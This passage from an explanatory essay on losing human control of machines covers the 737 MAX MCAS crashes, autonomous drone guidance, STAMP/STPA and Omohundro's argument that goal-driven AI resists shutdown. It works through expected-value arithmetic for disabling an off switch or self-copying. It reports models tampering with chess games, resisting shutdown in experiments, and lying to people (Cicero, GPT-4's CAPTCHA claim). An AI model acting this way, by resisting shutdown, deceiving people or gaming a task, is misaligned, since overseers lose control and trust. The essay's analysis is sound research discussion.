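On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with its left angle-of-attack sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than the right. After the pilots retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. They raised it, and five seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. The pushes stopped for almost two minutes while the flaps were out, but after the pilots retracted them again, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each push, but not fully towards the end. The aircraft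 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same fault and landed the plane. Their captain noticed the stabiliser moving automatically and used two cutout switches to disconnect its motor. When he turned the motor back on, the problem returned almost immediately, so he switched the motor off for the rest of the flight. The next crew did not benefit from what he had learned. According to the Indonesian finding reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, the aircraft's log mentioned neither the procedure he had used nor the stall warning that had continued throughout his flight. A written note might have done more for human control here than a change to the software.

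The second crash, of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019, killed 157 people and brought the total for both crashes to 346. The left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after take-off, while the right sensor's never went above 15.3. The table uses flight data from the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022). The stabiliser scale runs from 0, fully nose-down, to 17, with 4 as neutral.

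| Time since first push (min:sec) | Event | Stabiliser |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | MCAS pushes the nose down for 9 seconds | 4.6 to 2.1 |
| 0:14 | The captain trims nose-up for about 2 seconds | 2.3 |
| 0:22 | MCAS pushes again, and the captain's trim input stops it early | 2.3 after his correction |
| 0:38 | The crew switches off the stabiliser motor | 2.3 |
| 0:43 | MCAS issues a third command, but nothing moves | 2.3 |
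| 3:11 | Brief electric trim inputs show that the motor is back on | 2.3 |
| 3:21 | MCAS pushes for about 5 seconds | 2.3 to 1.0 |
| 3:44 | The recordings end | |

The cutout switches stopped MCAS, but they also disconnected the pilots' own electric trim and left the stabiliser well below neutral. The first officer told the captain that the trim was not working and asked to try it by hand. The captain agreed, but within seconds the first officer reported that this was not working either. For two and a half minutes the crew pulled back on the controls with an average force of 94 pounds (43 kilograms). The aircraft was also flying faster than its maximum operating speed, and according to The Independent, the pilots could not overcome the nose-down force at high speed. Within seconds of the last MCAS push, the aircraft was in a steep dive.

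Boeing had considered unintended MCAS activation during its safety assessment. It assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem and respond immediately, and it tested their responses in a simulator. But the test reproduced only the movement of the stabiliser and not the false sensor reading that could cause it, so the test pilots did not experience the vibrating control column and contradictory speed and altitude readings that the real crews did. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts might affect pilots.

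Boeing had also kept the crews poorly informed. The Indonesian investigators, quoted in The Independent, found that the fault was harder to diagnose because the aircraft manuals and pilot training left out MCAS. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* records that Boeing rejected the idea of an MCAS indicator light.

These crashes fit Wiener's warning that people may understand a fast machine only when it is too late, although speed was only part of the problem with MCAS. Stopping its next command did not undo its earlier ones. A person can switch off a machine and still fail to regain control of what it has already changed. MCAS's control over the tail was enough to cause this without general intelligence or a network connection.

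### Drones that finish an attack alone

The lack of a network connection contributed little to the 737 MAX crashes, but it can matter a great deal in a weapon, because the radio link between a drone and its operator is often the only way to call off an attack.

Armies still have a strong reason to make drones that can work without a radio link. A small attack drone typically sends video to its operator and receives steering commands by radio. An enemy can jam these commands by transmitting noise on the same frequency. In open air, a signal's strength falls with the square of the distance. If the operator is 10 kilometres from the drone and an equally powerful jammer is 500 metres from it, the jammer's signal arrives (10,000 ÷ 500)² = 400 times as strong. A jammer near the target is therefore most effective just before impact. Hills and buildings may also block the operator's signal as the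 drone descends.

Onboard software can take over for this last stretch. In a common arrangement, the operator marks a target in the video while the link still works. The drone's computer stores that part of the image, finds the closest match in each new frame, measures how far the match is from the centre, and steers to reduce that distance. At 20 metres a second, the final 500 metres take 25 seconds. Without a link, the operator cannot intervene if a civilian appears during that time or the software confuses the target with a similar object.

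In that arrangement, a person has chosen the target. Some loitering munitions, which circle over an area before attacking, can select the target themselves. Israel's Harpy, a design several decades old, searches for radar transmissions and dives at their source without needing an operator after launch.

Little reliable public information exists about how often drones finish attacks without a human operator. One of the clearer official accounts from 2025 describes Ukraine's 1 June attack on several Russian air bases, using drones that its agents had smuggled nearby in lorries. Ukraine's security service said that when some drones lost their signal, onboard software flew them along planned routes and set off their warheads at the designated targets. This is one side's account of its own operation. Wreckage may show that a drone carried a suitable computer, but it seldom reveals whether a person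 was steering at the end. Broad claims about autonomous attacks in 2025 and 2026 therefore need caution, especially when they come from manufacturers.

An artillery crew cannot call back a shell either, but they largely determine where it will land when they fire it. A drone's software, by contrast, keeps deciding where to steer after its operator has lost contact. This difference matters little during a 25-second approach to a tank that a person has marked, but much more if the weapon searches for an hour in a place where civilians may arrive after launch. The ICRC's argument about complex surroundings applies well to the longer search.

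Drones can also resist jamming without being autonomous. Both sides in the war in Ukraine have used drones that trail a long optical fibre, which carries video and commands and is immune to radio jamming. As long as the fibre does not break, the operator can watch the target and turn the drone away until the last moment. This control depends on the private line between drone and operator and requires no open network access. The drone is also much harder for a distant stranger to hijack than an internet-connected household robot.

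### Control as a property of the whole arrangement

It is hard to single out one part that was "out of control" in these cases. MCAS calculated its commands as Boeing had designed it to, and the cutout switches disconnected the motor as they should. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), a safety engineering approach that starts from this difficulty.

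STAMP treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a person or a machine, uses information from sensors to keep a system within required limits. Controllers can have controllers of their own, such as managers and regulators. An accident happens when the arrangement as a whole fails to enforce a limit, which can happen even if every part works as intended.

The related method, STPA, begins with the losses that people want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. Analysts then diagram who or what controls each part and how information comes back. Next, they look for control actions that would be unsafe in context. A controller may fail to act when it should, act when it should not, act at the wrong time, or stop too soon or too late. Finally, analysts ask what could cause each of these failures.

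All four failures occurred in the cases above. A drone operator without a link cannot send an abort command when one is needed. MCAS lowered the nose when there was no need. Sudduth's instructions for stopping the worm arrived too late. On the Ethiopian flight, the captain countered MCAS's second nose-down push but stopped trimming before the aircraft was back in balance. A better sensor would have prevented the false reading on the 737 MAX, but so many other weaknesses contributed that blaming the sensor alone makes little sense.

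Barrett and colleagues adapt the method to AI by asking what could go wrong at each point in a control loop with a human controller and an AI system. In their worked example, a national intelligence agency uses AI agents to monitor chats. The researchers look for failures in the people directing the agents, the way commands are sent, the agents themselves, and the information that comes back. Making the agents more accurate would not necessarily give the agency control of the system, because the people in charge might, for example, process information too slowly to keep up.

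The paper acknowledges that its method has limits. No hazard analysis can guarantee that it will find every danger, and Barrett and colleagues did not compare theirs with alternatives. They studied a single simple loop and left out regulators, management and interactions between several AI agents. The 737 MAX shows how much such an omission can matter, because its crews were working within assumptions that Boeing had made and the regulator had accepted. It also shows that identifying a hazard is not enough, because Boeing had identified this one but misjudged what people would do when it occurred.

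It is also unclear whether the approach could work for an AI system far more capable than its controllers. Barrett and colleagues note that analysts have already applied STPA to arrangements in which a weaker intelligence controls a stronger one, such as a chief executive in charge of thousands of employees. They admit the comparison is imperfect, because AI could differ in speed and in the scale of its deception. They suggest that if no effective control structure is possible, the analysis may at least persuade designers not to build the system. That would be valuable, but it depends on designers recognising the problem beforehand, which Boeing failed to do.

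### Accidents that the system does not try to continue

One reply is that such accidents have little to do with AI escaping human control, because they are bounded. A faulty machine may do terrible damage, but it has no goal that would lead it to keep the accident going. When the Ethiopian crew switched off the stabiliser motor, MCAS's third command had no effect, and the software had no means of looking for another way to move the tail. It had no representation of the pilots, as opponents or otherwise. A drone's tracking software likewise has nothing to pursue after the warhead explodes.

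MCAS was not a case of active loss of control, although it might look like one because it repeatedly overrode the pilots' corrections. It did so only because a timer and a false sensor reading triggered the same nose-down command each time. If the sensor had recovered, the commands would have stopped.

The worm fits the reply less well. Morris designed it to be hard to detect and remove, and the one-in-seven rule was a defence against people who might try to block it. Each copy also regularly replaced itself with a new process, which made it harder to spot. A program can therefore work against correction without understanding anything, if its author builds in the means. But the worm's defences were fixed, and it could not respond to a new repair by inventing another way in. This is largely why a loose group of researchers could defeat it in two days.

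A "bounded" failure can also do great harm. Each 737 MAX malfunction ended when the aircraft crashed, but other aircraft carried the same software, and the second crash came 132 days after the first. The 737 MAX stayed in service between the crashes because people believed that new instructions to pilots would be enough, not because of anything MCAS did. Wiener's war machine would be even worse, since a single failure by a narrow system in charge of nuclear weapons might be catastrophic. The reply is therefore right about what these systems pursue, but it does not show that they are safe to put in charge of something important.

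Barrett and colleagues' analysis also includes a failure that none of these machines could produce. In this failure, an AI system has goals its designers did not intend, and it obeys commands, including shutdown commands, only when they do not interfere with its goals. Repairing a sensor or restoring a radio link would not fix this, because the system would receive the command correctly and still not comply.

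## The chess robot that resists being switched off

In *The basic AI drives*, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that intelligent systems with harmless goals can still do harm unless people design them carefully. His example, from a talk at the same conference published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), was a robot with the goal of playing good chess. He said it would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself and steal resources, like a "human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

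Neither Deep Blue nor any other game program described so far resisted being switched off. Either Omohundro was wrong about his chess robot, or the robot differs from those programs in some important way.

### The argument and its arithmetic

Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that has a goal and takes the actions in the world that are most likely to achieve it. The definition applies whether its builders used neural networks, theorem provers or anything else.

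He then assumes that a sufficiently powerful system will be rational in the economist's sense, meaning that it acts as if it had a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, and chooses the action with the highest expected number. His reason is that other agents can exploit a system that behaves differently. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever, wasting time and energy. A system able to improve itself would look for such weaknesses and remove them.

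The utility function in Omohundro's example counts only chess. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) gives a later version, in which the robot's score rewards winning as many games as possible against good players and includes no penalty for hurting anyone. A robot that is off wins no games, so anything that keeps it on tends to raise its expected score. Staying on therefore becomes an instrumental goal, even though nobody programmed a survival instinct.

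Suppose, using invented numbers, that the robot would win 1,000 games in the coming year, but there is a 50% chance that its operator will switch it off before the first one. It can leave the switch alone, or it can use the time it would take to win ten games to disable the switch, copy itself to another computer or get faster hardware. Disabling the switch has a 90% chance of working, but if it fails, the operator turns the robot off for good. Copying has an 80% chance of working, and the copy then wins 1,000 games of its own. Faster hardware would raise the year's total to 1,200, minus the ten lost wins.

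| Action | Calculation | Expected wins |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 0.5 × 1,000 | 500 |
| Get faster hardware | 0.5 × 1,190 | 595 |
| Disable the switch | 0.9 × 990 | 891 |
| Make a copy | 0.5 × 990 + 0.8 × 1,000 | 1,295 |

Every alternative beats leaving the switch alone, and copying does best. This ranking depends on the assumed numbers and on the robot's goal. If the chance of shutdown were only 5%, leaving the switch alone would give 950 expected wins, more than the 891 from disabling it. A robot that has already won the only game it needs to win gains nothing by staying on.

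Designers could subtract 1,000 points for tampering with the switch, lowering that option's score to −109. But copying would still score 1,295, because the penalty does not cover it. Omohundro (2016) wrote in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that simple proposals tend to produce the same behaviour in a more complicated form, although he had seen no evidence that giving machines suitable goals was extremely hard.

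The robot would resist changes to its goal for the same reason. If somebody made it play checkers as well, it would play less chess, so the change would score badly under its current goal. Omohundro also noticed a loophole like the one in Samuel's footnote. If the utility function refers to an internal counter of games won, the robot can increase the counter without playing.

### Russell's coffee robot

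Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, makes the argument with a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee. In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, 2016), he starts from Wiener's warning about the purpose people put into a machine. He argues that the robot would have a strong incentive to disable its off switch, or even to kill anyone who might interfere, because, as he put it elsewhere, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

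Russell's remedy is to make the robot serve its owner's preferences while leaving it unsure what they are. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), Russell and his co-authors worked out when this would help. Their robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a person decide whether to stop it.

Suppose the robot estimates a 70% chance that coffee is worth 10 points to its owner and a 30% chance that it would do 10 points of harm, perhaps because a doctor has forbidden caffeine. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 points on average. If the owner always decides correctly, waiting for the owner's decision is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 points, because the owner stops the robot whenever the coffee would do harm. The robot gains an average of three points by leaving its switch alone.

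This gain shrinks if the owner makes mistakes. If the owner decides wrongly one time in ten, waiting is worth 6 points. At three times in ten, it is worth 4, no better than acting at once. As an example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. The gain also disappears if the robot is already certain what its owner wants.

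Omohundro's chess robot is certain that its objective is to win chess games, not to benefit its owner. If the owner reaches for the switch, that may be strong evidence that something is wrong, but it doesn't change how many games the robot would win by staying on.

### Broersen's reply

In *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, a blog post from the research project Responsible Intelligent Systems, Jan Broersen replied that the argument rested on a mistake about what a chess program is. He wrote that every AI program built so far searches a space that people have defined, which for a chess program is the game of chess. He doubted that such a program has goals at all, but was willing to talk as if it did.

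His main objection is that the goal has no meaning outside the space people defined it for. More computing power lets a chess program search further among chess moves, but it cannot lead the program to consider stealing a computer, because that is not a chess move and the program has no way to score it. On this view, the last three rows of the table above would never arise for Deep Blue. Deep Blue's history supports him, since a 4,000-fold increase in speed over its predecessors gave it no new kinds of action to consider.

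Broersen anticipated the obvious answer, that a chess program's search space could include actions in the world. He thought this assumed what Omohundro had to prove. He argued that if a military drone can identify and kill people, it would be unsurprising for it to kill its opponent after somebody taught it chess.

He was right about ordinary chess programs, but people do not always know everything a search space contains. GenProg, the program that deleted the files holding the correct answers, was searching a space of possible software repairs that its designers had defined, and that space included deleting files. Legal chess moves are a much safer space because anyone can list them all.

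Broersen also could not imagine a manageable search space as broad as human intelligence. That doubt was reasonable when most AI programs were specialised, but a language model can propose actions in ordinary words without anyone listing them beforehand. Broersen meant his drone example to show that Omohundro had changed the subject, but it now reads more like a description of what developers do when they give a general-purpose model a narrow task.

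### A narrow goal joined to general knowledge

The two men were therefore describing different machines. Omohundro's robot has a narrow goal, but it must know a great deal that has nothing to do with chess. It must know that it is a machine, that its operator can turn it off with a switch, and that it can't win games while it is off. It must also know how it could avoid being switched off.

Even this knowledge is not enough to make a system resist shutdown. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a system may score continued operation above stopping and still do nothing about it. To resist, it also needs a policy that acts on the difference in scores and an available action that affects the shutdown. A robot with no arm and no access to its own controls might calculate that it should disable its off switch but have no way to do so.

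In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith sets out three requirements and focuses on systems that meet all of them. Deep Blue is a good test of whether these requirements separate dangerous machines from merely skilful ones.

Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. Deep Blue beat the best human at chess, but that gave it no power over anybody, so it fails this condition. Winning might have brought IBM some money and publicity, but the program could not use either.

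Deep Blue probably meets Carlsmith's condition of agentic planning, which requires a system to make and carry out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. Carlsmith counts AlphaGo as meeting it, and Deep Blue likewise used a model of chess to choose moves that led toward winning. An operator moved the pieces, but Carlsmith does not require a system to have any particular means of acting.

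The remaining condition is strategic awareness, which means that the model a system plans with must represent the effects of gaining or losing power over people and the real world. Carlsmith's test is roughly whether the system could predict the results of resisting shutdown, or of getting more computing power, as accurately as a person could, and use that knowledge in its plans. AlphaGo and Deep Blue fail this test because their models cover only Go and chess.

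Planning ability alone did not make Deep Blue dangerous. A much better chess player with the same representation would fail the same two conditions. Omohundro's robot meets all three because he described it as sufficiently powerful, which assumes the knowledge and abilities that Deep Blue lacked.

Dubhashi and Lappin (2017), in *AI Dangers*, objected to a similar story about a machine that makes paper clips. They thought the case for superintelligent machines threatening humanity rested largely on "mere logical possibility", partly because recent advances had all been in narrow tasks such as recognising images. That part of their objection is out of date now that general-purpose models exist. Their stronger point was that the danger needs an estimate of how likely it is, which a consistent story does not provide.

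### How strong the incentive is

Instrumental goals can appear without general knowledge if they concern things inside the task. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world. The hiders scored for staying out of sight and the seekers for seeing them. Neither team scored for touching the blocks and ramps, yet both learned to take control of them, a form of resource acquisition limited to what the simulation contained. The hiders blocked doorways, the seekers used a ramp to get in anyway, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramp away first.

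Carlsmith considers it an empirical question whether a system with wider knowledge would do the same in the real world. He imagines an AI system that runs an electrical grid and wrongly sends power to one town and not another during storms. It might just keep doing that, or it might break into other computers to calculate its deliveries better. Carlsmith thinks training could produce a system that never considers plans of the second kind, but that this would be delicate because the system would have to ignore something useful that it was able to recognise.

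The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow makes a related objection, which *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises. If an agent's basic desires were chosen at random, instrumental reasoning would bias the agent toward certain choices without guaranteeing them. Such a bias can matter a great deal in a system that makes millions of choices, but it does not justify Omohundro's flat prediction that the robot *will* resist.

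Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, disputes the inference from agents with one goal to agents with several. An agent may care about chess and also about what people want, and staying on could serve the first goal while violating the second. Showing that survival helps with one goal therefore does not show that an agent with several goals will try to survive. To support fears of catastrophe, the argument would also have to show that agents would resist shutdown even when staying on would be disastrous for people.

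Thorstad applies the same point to a proof by another philosopher, Elliott Thornley. Thornley showed that, under six assumptions, an agent will reliably prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen when nobody presses it. One assumption is that the agent cares only about the results, not about whether it has tampered with the button. Thorstad compares the agent with his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting from the pavement but drops it when told to. The dog's preference changes once somebody has asked. An agent that respected human wishes might likewise prefer to stay on but still comply with a request to stop.

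This reply works well for agents that have such respect, but the chess robot has none. Its narrow goal makes it dangerous because its score includes nothing to weigh against winning. Deep Blue was harmless because its knowledge was narrow. Calling both machines "narrow" hides the difference between a narrow goal and narrow knowledge.

Some researchers have tried to remove the incentive to resist shutdown without teaching the agent human values. Thorstad describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained simple agents to collect coins on a grid where they could prolong the game by reaching a button. The training rewarded them for collecting coins efficiently in a game of any given length, and for choosing each length equally often. A chess robot trained this way would play as well as it could for as long as it stayed on, and would not try to stay on longer. The drawback is that it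 would also pass up extra time when its owner wanted it to continue.

### Language models told to win

*Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, published in February 2025 by Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research, is the nearest thing to a test of the chess robot. The researchers told language-model agents to win against Stockfish, a chess engine far too strong for them. Some agents tampered with the game instead of looking for better moves.

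OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1, two models trained to reason at length before answering, did this without a hint from the researchers. According to MIT Technology Review, o1-preview tried it in 45 of 122 games, or 37%, and won seven games that way. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried it only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work.

Both sides in these games were trying to win at chess. Stockfish was much the better player, but it could consider only legal moves. The language models could also treat the game as a program running on a computer, which gave them options that a chess engine does not have. They had these options because of their more general knowledge, not greater skill at chess. Broersen set this case aside when he said that a system with a wider search space would naturally find such strategies.

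The experiment is weaker evidence about self-preservation, because nobody threatened to switch the agents off, and an instruction to win does not by itself require a fair win. The result is closer to the boat that scored points without finishing its race, except that the language models could draw on knowledge from outside the game. The effect of the prompt also suggests that the behaviour depends heavily on what a model takes its instructions to allow.

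An experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, which Thorstad discusses in detail, did involve shutdown. They gave 13 leading models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

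The prompt's wording affected shutdown resistance here too. With an instruction to comply with shutdown, the resistance rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when the prompt added that models should comply even if shutdown interrupted their work, and to 2% when the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

Researchers at Google DeepMind then tested three leading models with clearer instructions. Resistance disappeared when the researchers explained how to comply. It also disappeared when they told the models that the purpose of the shutdown was to wipe them and replace them with a more capable system. A system protecting its own existence should have resisted more after hearing that, so unclear instructions seem a better explanation than a wish to survive.

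Omohundro's argument, however, requires only a task that shutdown would interrupt, not a wish to survive. The first results fit that fairly well, because the models had been asked to finish a list of problems. The later results suggest that these models, unlike the chess robot, are also influenced by what people tell them about stopping. Thorstad adds that the experiment covered a single harmless task and that most of the stubborn resistance came from one model. The three most resistant models all date from 2025, so the exact rates are weak evidence about their successors.

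### Bluffing and broken promises

Game programs that mislead people fall between Deep Blue and these language models. Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook developed Pluribus, which plays six-player no-limit Texas hold'em poker. Brown and Sandholm (2019) tested it over 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time. It won an average of 4.8 big blinds (a standard forced bet) per hundred hands, a very high rate at that level.

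Pluribus learned by playing against copies of itself, starting with random moves. After each practice hand, the program went back over one player's decisions, calculated how much better or worse the alternatives would have done, and made the better ones more likely. The training took eight days on one 64-core server and cost about $144 at the cloud prices of the time.

Bluffing follows from the arithmetic of betting. If there is $100 in the pot and a player bets another $100, the opponent must pay $100 for a chance to win $200. If the player bets only with strong hands, the opponent should always fold. If one bet in three is a bluff, an opponent who always calls wins $200 once and loses $100 twice in every three calls. That breaks even, so the opponent gains nothing by always calling or always folding.

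Pluribus does something similar on a much larger scale. It works out what it would do with every hand it might be holding and balances its bets across all of them before playing the hand it has. It never adjusts to the people at the table. In Popular Science's *Artificial intelligence can now dominate at the poker table*, Noam Brown explains that the aim is to be unpredictable. A professional who folds to a bluff has formed a false belief, but Pluribus needs to represent only that person's cards, bets and possible strategies.

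Cicero, an AI system from Meta, could communicate with people much more freely. It played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then move simultaneously, and it wrote its messages in ordinary English. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports on 40 online games that Cicero played against 82 people who did not know they were playing a machine. It sent 5,277 messages, averaged more than twice its opponents' score and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game.

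Cicero combined a planning module, which predicted what each player would do and chose Cicero's moves, with a language model that turned those plans into messages. The language model was trained first on text from the internet and then on messages from about 40,000 human games. Bakhtin and colleagues tied each message to the move Cicero intended to make that turn, partly to keep Cicero honest. Filters removed messages that contradicted the plan or would weaken Cicero's position by revealing too much. The planning module updated the plan whenever Cicero sent or received a message, so a sincere promise could be out of date minutes later.

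Cicero's developers described it as "largely honest and helpful". Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) examined the game records and disagreed in *AI Deception*. In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there, and told Germany that England had been fooled and the attack could go ahead. In another exchange, after a ten-minute technical failure, Cicero said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

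Park and colleagues call the North Sea promise premeditated, because Cicero made it after planning the attack with Germany. That sequence supports the word, but Cicero's design gives some reason to doubt it. Bakhtin and colleagues say that Cicero reasoned about dialogue only in terms of the current turn and did not consider how its messages would affect later relationships. A separate model that imitated human players supplied its intentions for future turns. The promise misled England either way, but it may have come partly from copying how people talk in Diplomacy. Cicero's mention of a girlfriend looks even more like imitation, since no planned move required it.

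### Whether deception carries over

Meta did not dispute the deceptions. According to an Agence France-Presse report in the Taipei Times (2024), it replied that Cicero was "purely a research project" with models trained solely to play Diplomacy, and that it had no plans to use Cicero in products. Meta was, in effect, relying on Cicero's narrowness to contain the problem.

Park and colleagues treat such cases as a warning about AI in general. They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, a definition that deliberately does not require the system to have beliefs or goals. Harin Sellahewa, a computing professor at the University of Buckingham, raised the question of intention in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to paper suggesting AI systems are already skilled at deceiving*. Intention may matter little to someone who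 has been misled, but it matters more for predicting what else a system might do.

The definition covers very different mechanisms. One example is Ofria's digital organisms, which copied themselves slowly only during his test. Another is a simulated robot hand that OpenAI trained to grasp a ball, using human approval as the reward. The hand learned to hover between the ball and the camera, which made it look as if it had grasped the ball. Park and colleagues acknowledge that it did this without any awareness of the person judging it. There is little reason to expect the hand to deceive in conversation, because it had learned only where to stop.

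Pluribus's bluffing is similar because it consists of probabilities for bets, which have no use outside poker. Cicero is harder to classify because its language model had learned from general text and could have produced sentences about other subjects. But the planning module that made its messages effective dealt only with Diplomacy moves, so Cicero had no plans for which a lie about the real world would be useful.

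General-purpose models lack this separation. Park and colleagues describe a test in which GPT-4 had to hire a person to solve an online puzzle meant to keep out robots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. A human evaluator had given it hints when it got stuck, but had not suggested lying. In another experiment, researchers asked models which room they would point out to a burglar looking for an expensive item. GPT-4 chose the room with the cheap item 98% of the time, and less advanced models did so less reliably.

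Many people would approve of lying to the burglar, so the second result is better evidence of an ability to deceive than of a harmful tendency. But that ability can transfer between tasks, because knowing what people believe and how words change those beliefs is useful in a parlour game, a negotiation or a safety test. Meta's reply was therefore reasonable for Cicero as built, but it would not apply to a general-purpose model assigned to play Diplomacy.

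## AlphaGo Zero, GPT-3 and the laws that separate narrow from general models

Omohundro's chess robot needed general knowledge that Deep Blue lacked. If enough training compute could supply that knowledge, a narrow program might become dangerous just by being trained with more compute. We can't test this with Deep Blue, because people chose its features. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind published in 2017, learned its own features, and so did GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI published in 2020. They used roughly the same amount of training compute, but AlphaGo Zero could only play Go, while GPT-3 could translate, answer general-knowledge questions, write passable news articles and do some arithmetic.

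### Two training runs of similar size

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, lists AlphaGo Zero at 3.41 × 10²³ FLOP and GPT-3 at 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP in its database *Compute-intensive models*.

The GPT-3 figure comes from its developers. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, calculated it from the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training run:

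training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens
= 6 × 174.6 billion × 300 billion
≈ 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP

For each token, the model performs one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Training then works backward through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of six. The formula ignores attention, the step in which the model compares tokens with one another, because it typically adds less than 10%.

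The figure for AlphaGo Zero is less certain. As a cross-check, Epoch AI multiplied 29 million practice games by 211 moves a game and 0.8 seconds a move. That comes to 155 years of play, which DeepMind fitted into 40 days by running many games at once. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) cites another count, in which GPT-3 used 1.5 times as much training compute as AlphaGo Zero, and treats its own estimates as uncertain by a factor of two. The two training runs were therefore about the same size, and the 9% gap between Epoch AI's figures is too small to mean much.

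### Learning from nothing but Go

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes how AlphaGo Zero learned. It began with the rules and random moves, and saw no human games. Its neural network took in the stones on the board and the recent history of the game, and produced a probability for each possible move and a forecast of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

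Before each move, the program searched ahead, guided by the network. The search favoured moves that had led to good positions so far, and moves that the network rated highly but the search had seldom tried. The moves it ended up examining most were usually better than the network's first suggestions, so the program used them as lessons. Training adjusted the network to reduce this error:

error = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

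Here *v* is the forecast and *z* is the actual result. For each move, *p* is the network's probability and *π* is the share the search gave it. The last term keeps the parameters, θ, from growing too large. Suppose the network gave a move a 10% probability and forecast a result of 0.2, but the search gave the move 60% and the player won. The squared error in the forecast is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. Training would raise the forecast toward 1 and the move's probability toward 60%, and the improved network would then guide a better search. Samuel's program had learned in a similar way, by adjusting its score for the current position to match a score from further ahead.

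After three days of training and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. DeepMind then trained a network with twice as many layers for 40 days. This second version, which is the one in Epoch AI's database, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. Judging by the number of games and the size of the network, the longer run used roughly 12 times as much compute. The extra compute made the program better at Go, but it could still only choose one of 361 points or pass.

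### Learning from text

GPT-3 was trained to predict the next token in a passage. About four-fifths of the text came from web pages, and the rest from books and Wikipedia. It wasn't trained separately to translate or answer questions, but a user could describe a task in the prompt, or give a few examples, such as English sentences with their French translations, and GPT-3 would often continue the pattern.

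On a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64% with only an instruction and 71% with examples. People who tried to distinguish its short news articles from human ones were right about 52% of the time. Given examples, it added two-digit numbers perfectly and three-digit numbers correctly 80% of the time, but it got only 9% of five-digit sums right. It could almost never unscramble a word spelled backward. On a test of whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, it scored 51%, about the same as guessing.

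### Why the same compute gave different results

Training keeps whatever reduces the error that the designers measure. AlphaGo Zero's error depended only on Go, so representing France or an off switch could not have reduced it. GPT-3's error depended on how well it predicted the next word in text on almost every subject, so storing the capital of France and learning a rough method for addition both reduced it. Text can also describe almost any task, including translating a letter, which a Go position cannot express.

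AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3 are not perfectly matched. AlphaGo Zero spent much of its compute generating games, had only 46 million parameters against GPT-3's 175 billion, and used a different kind of neural network. But neither its size nor its type of network seems to explain its narrowness. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a transformer, the kind of network behind GPT-3, on positions from 10 million chess games. With 270 million parameters, it was larger than the smallest model in the GPT-3 family. It played chess very well but could do nothing else.

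AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3 each had an ability relevant to human control that the other lacked. AlphaGo Zero planned toward a goal, but it modeled only a Go board and so lacked what Carlsmith calls strategic awareness. GPT-3 had learned from text about computers, companies and off switches, but it did little or none of what he calls agentic planning. It had no lasting goal, no tools of its own and no memory beyond the 2,048 tokens it could process at once. Developers have since combined the two approaches by training language models through trial and error on tasks with checkable results. OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1, which tampered with their chess games against Stockfish, were both trained this way.

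### What scale adds to a general model

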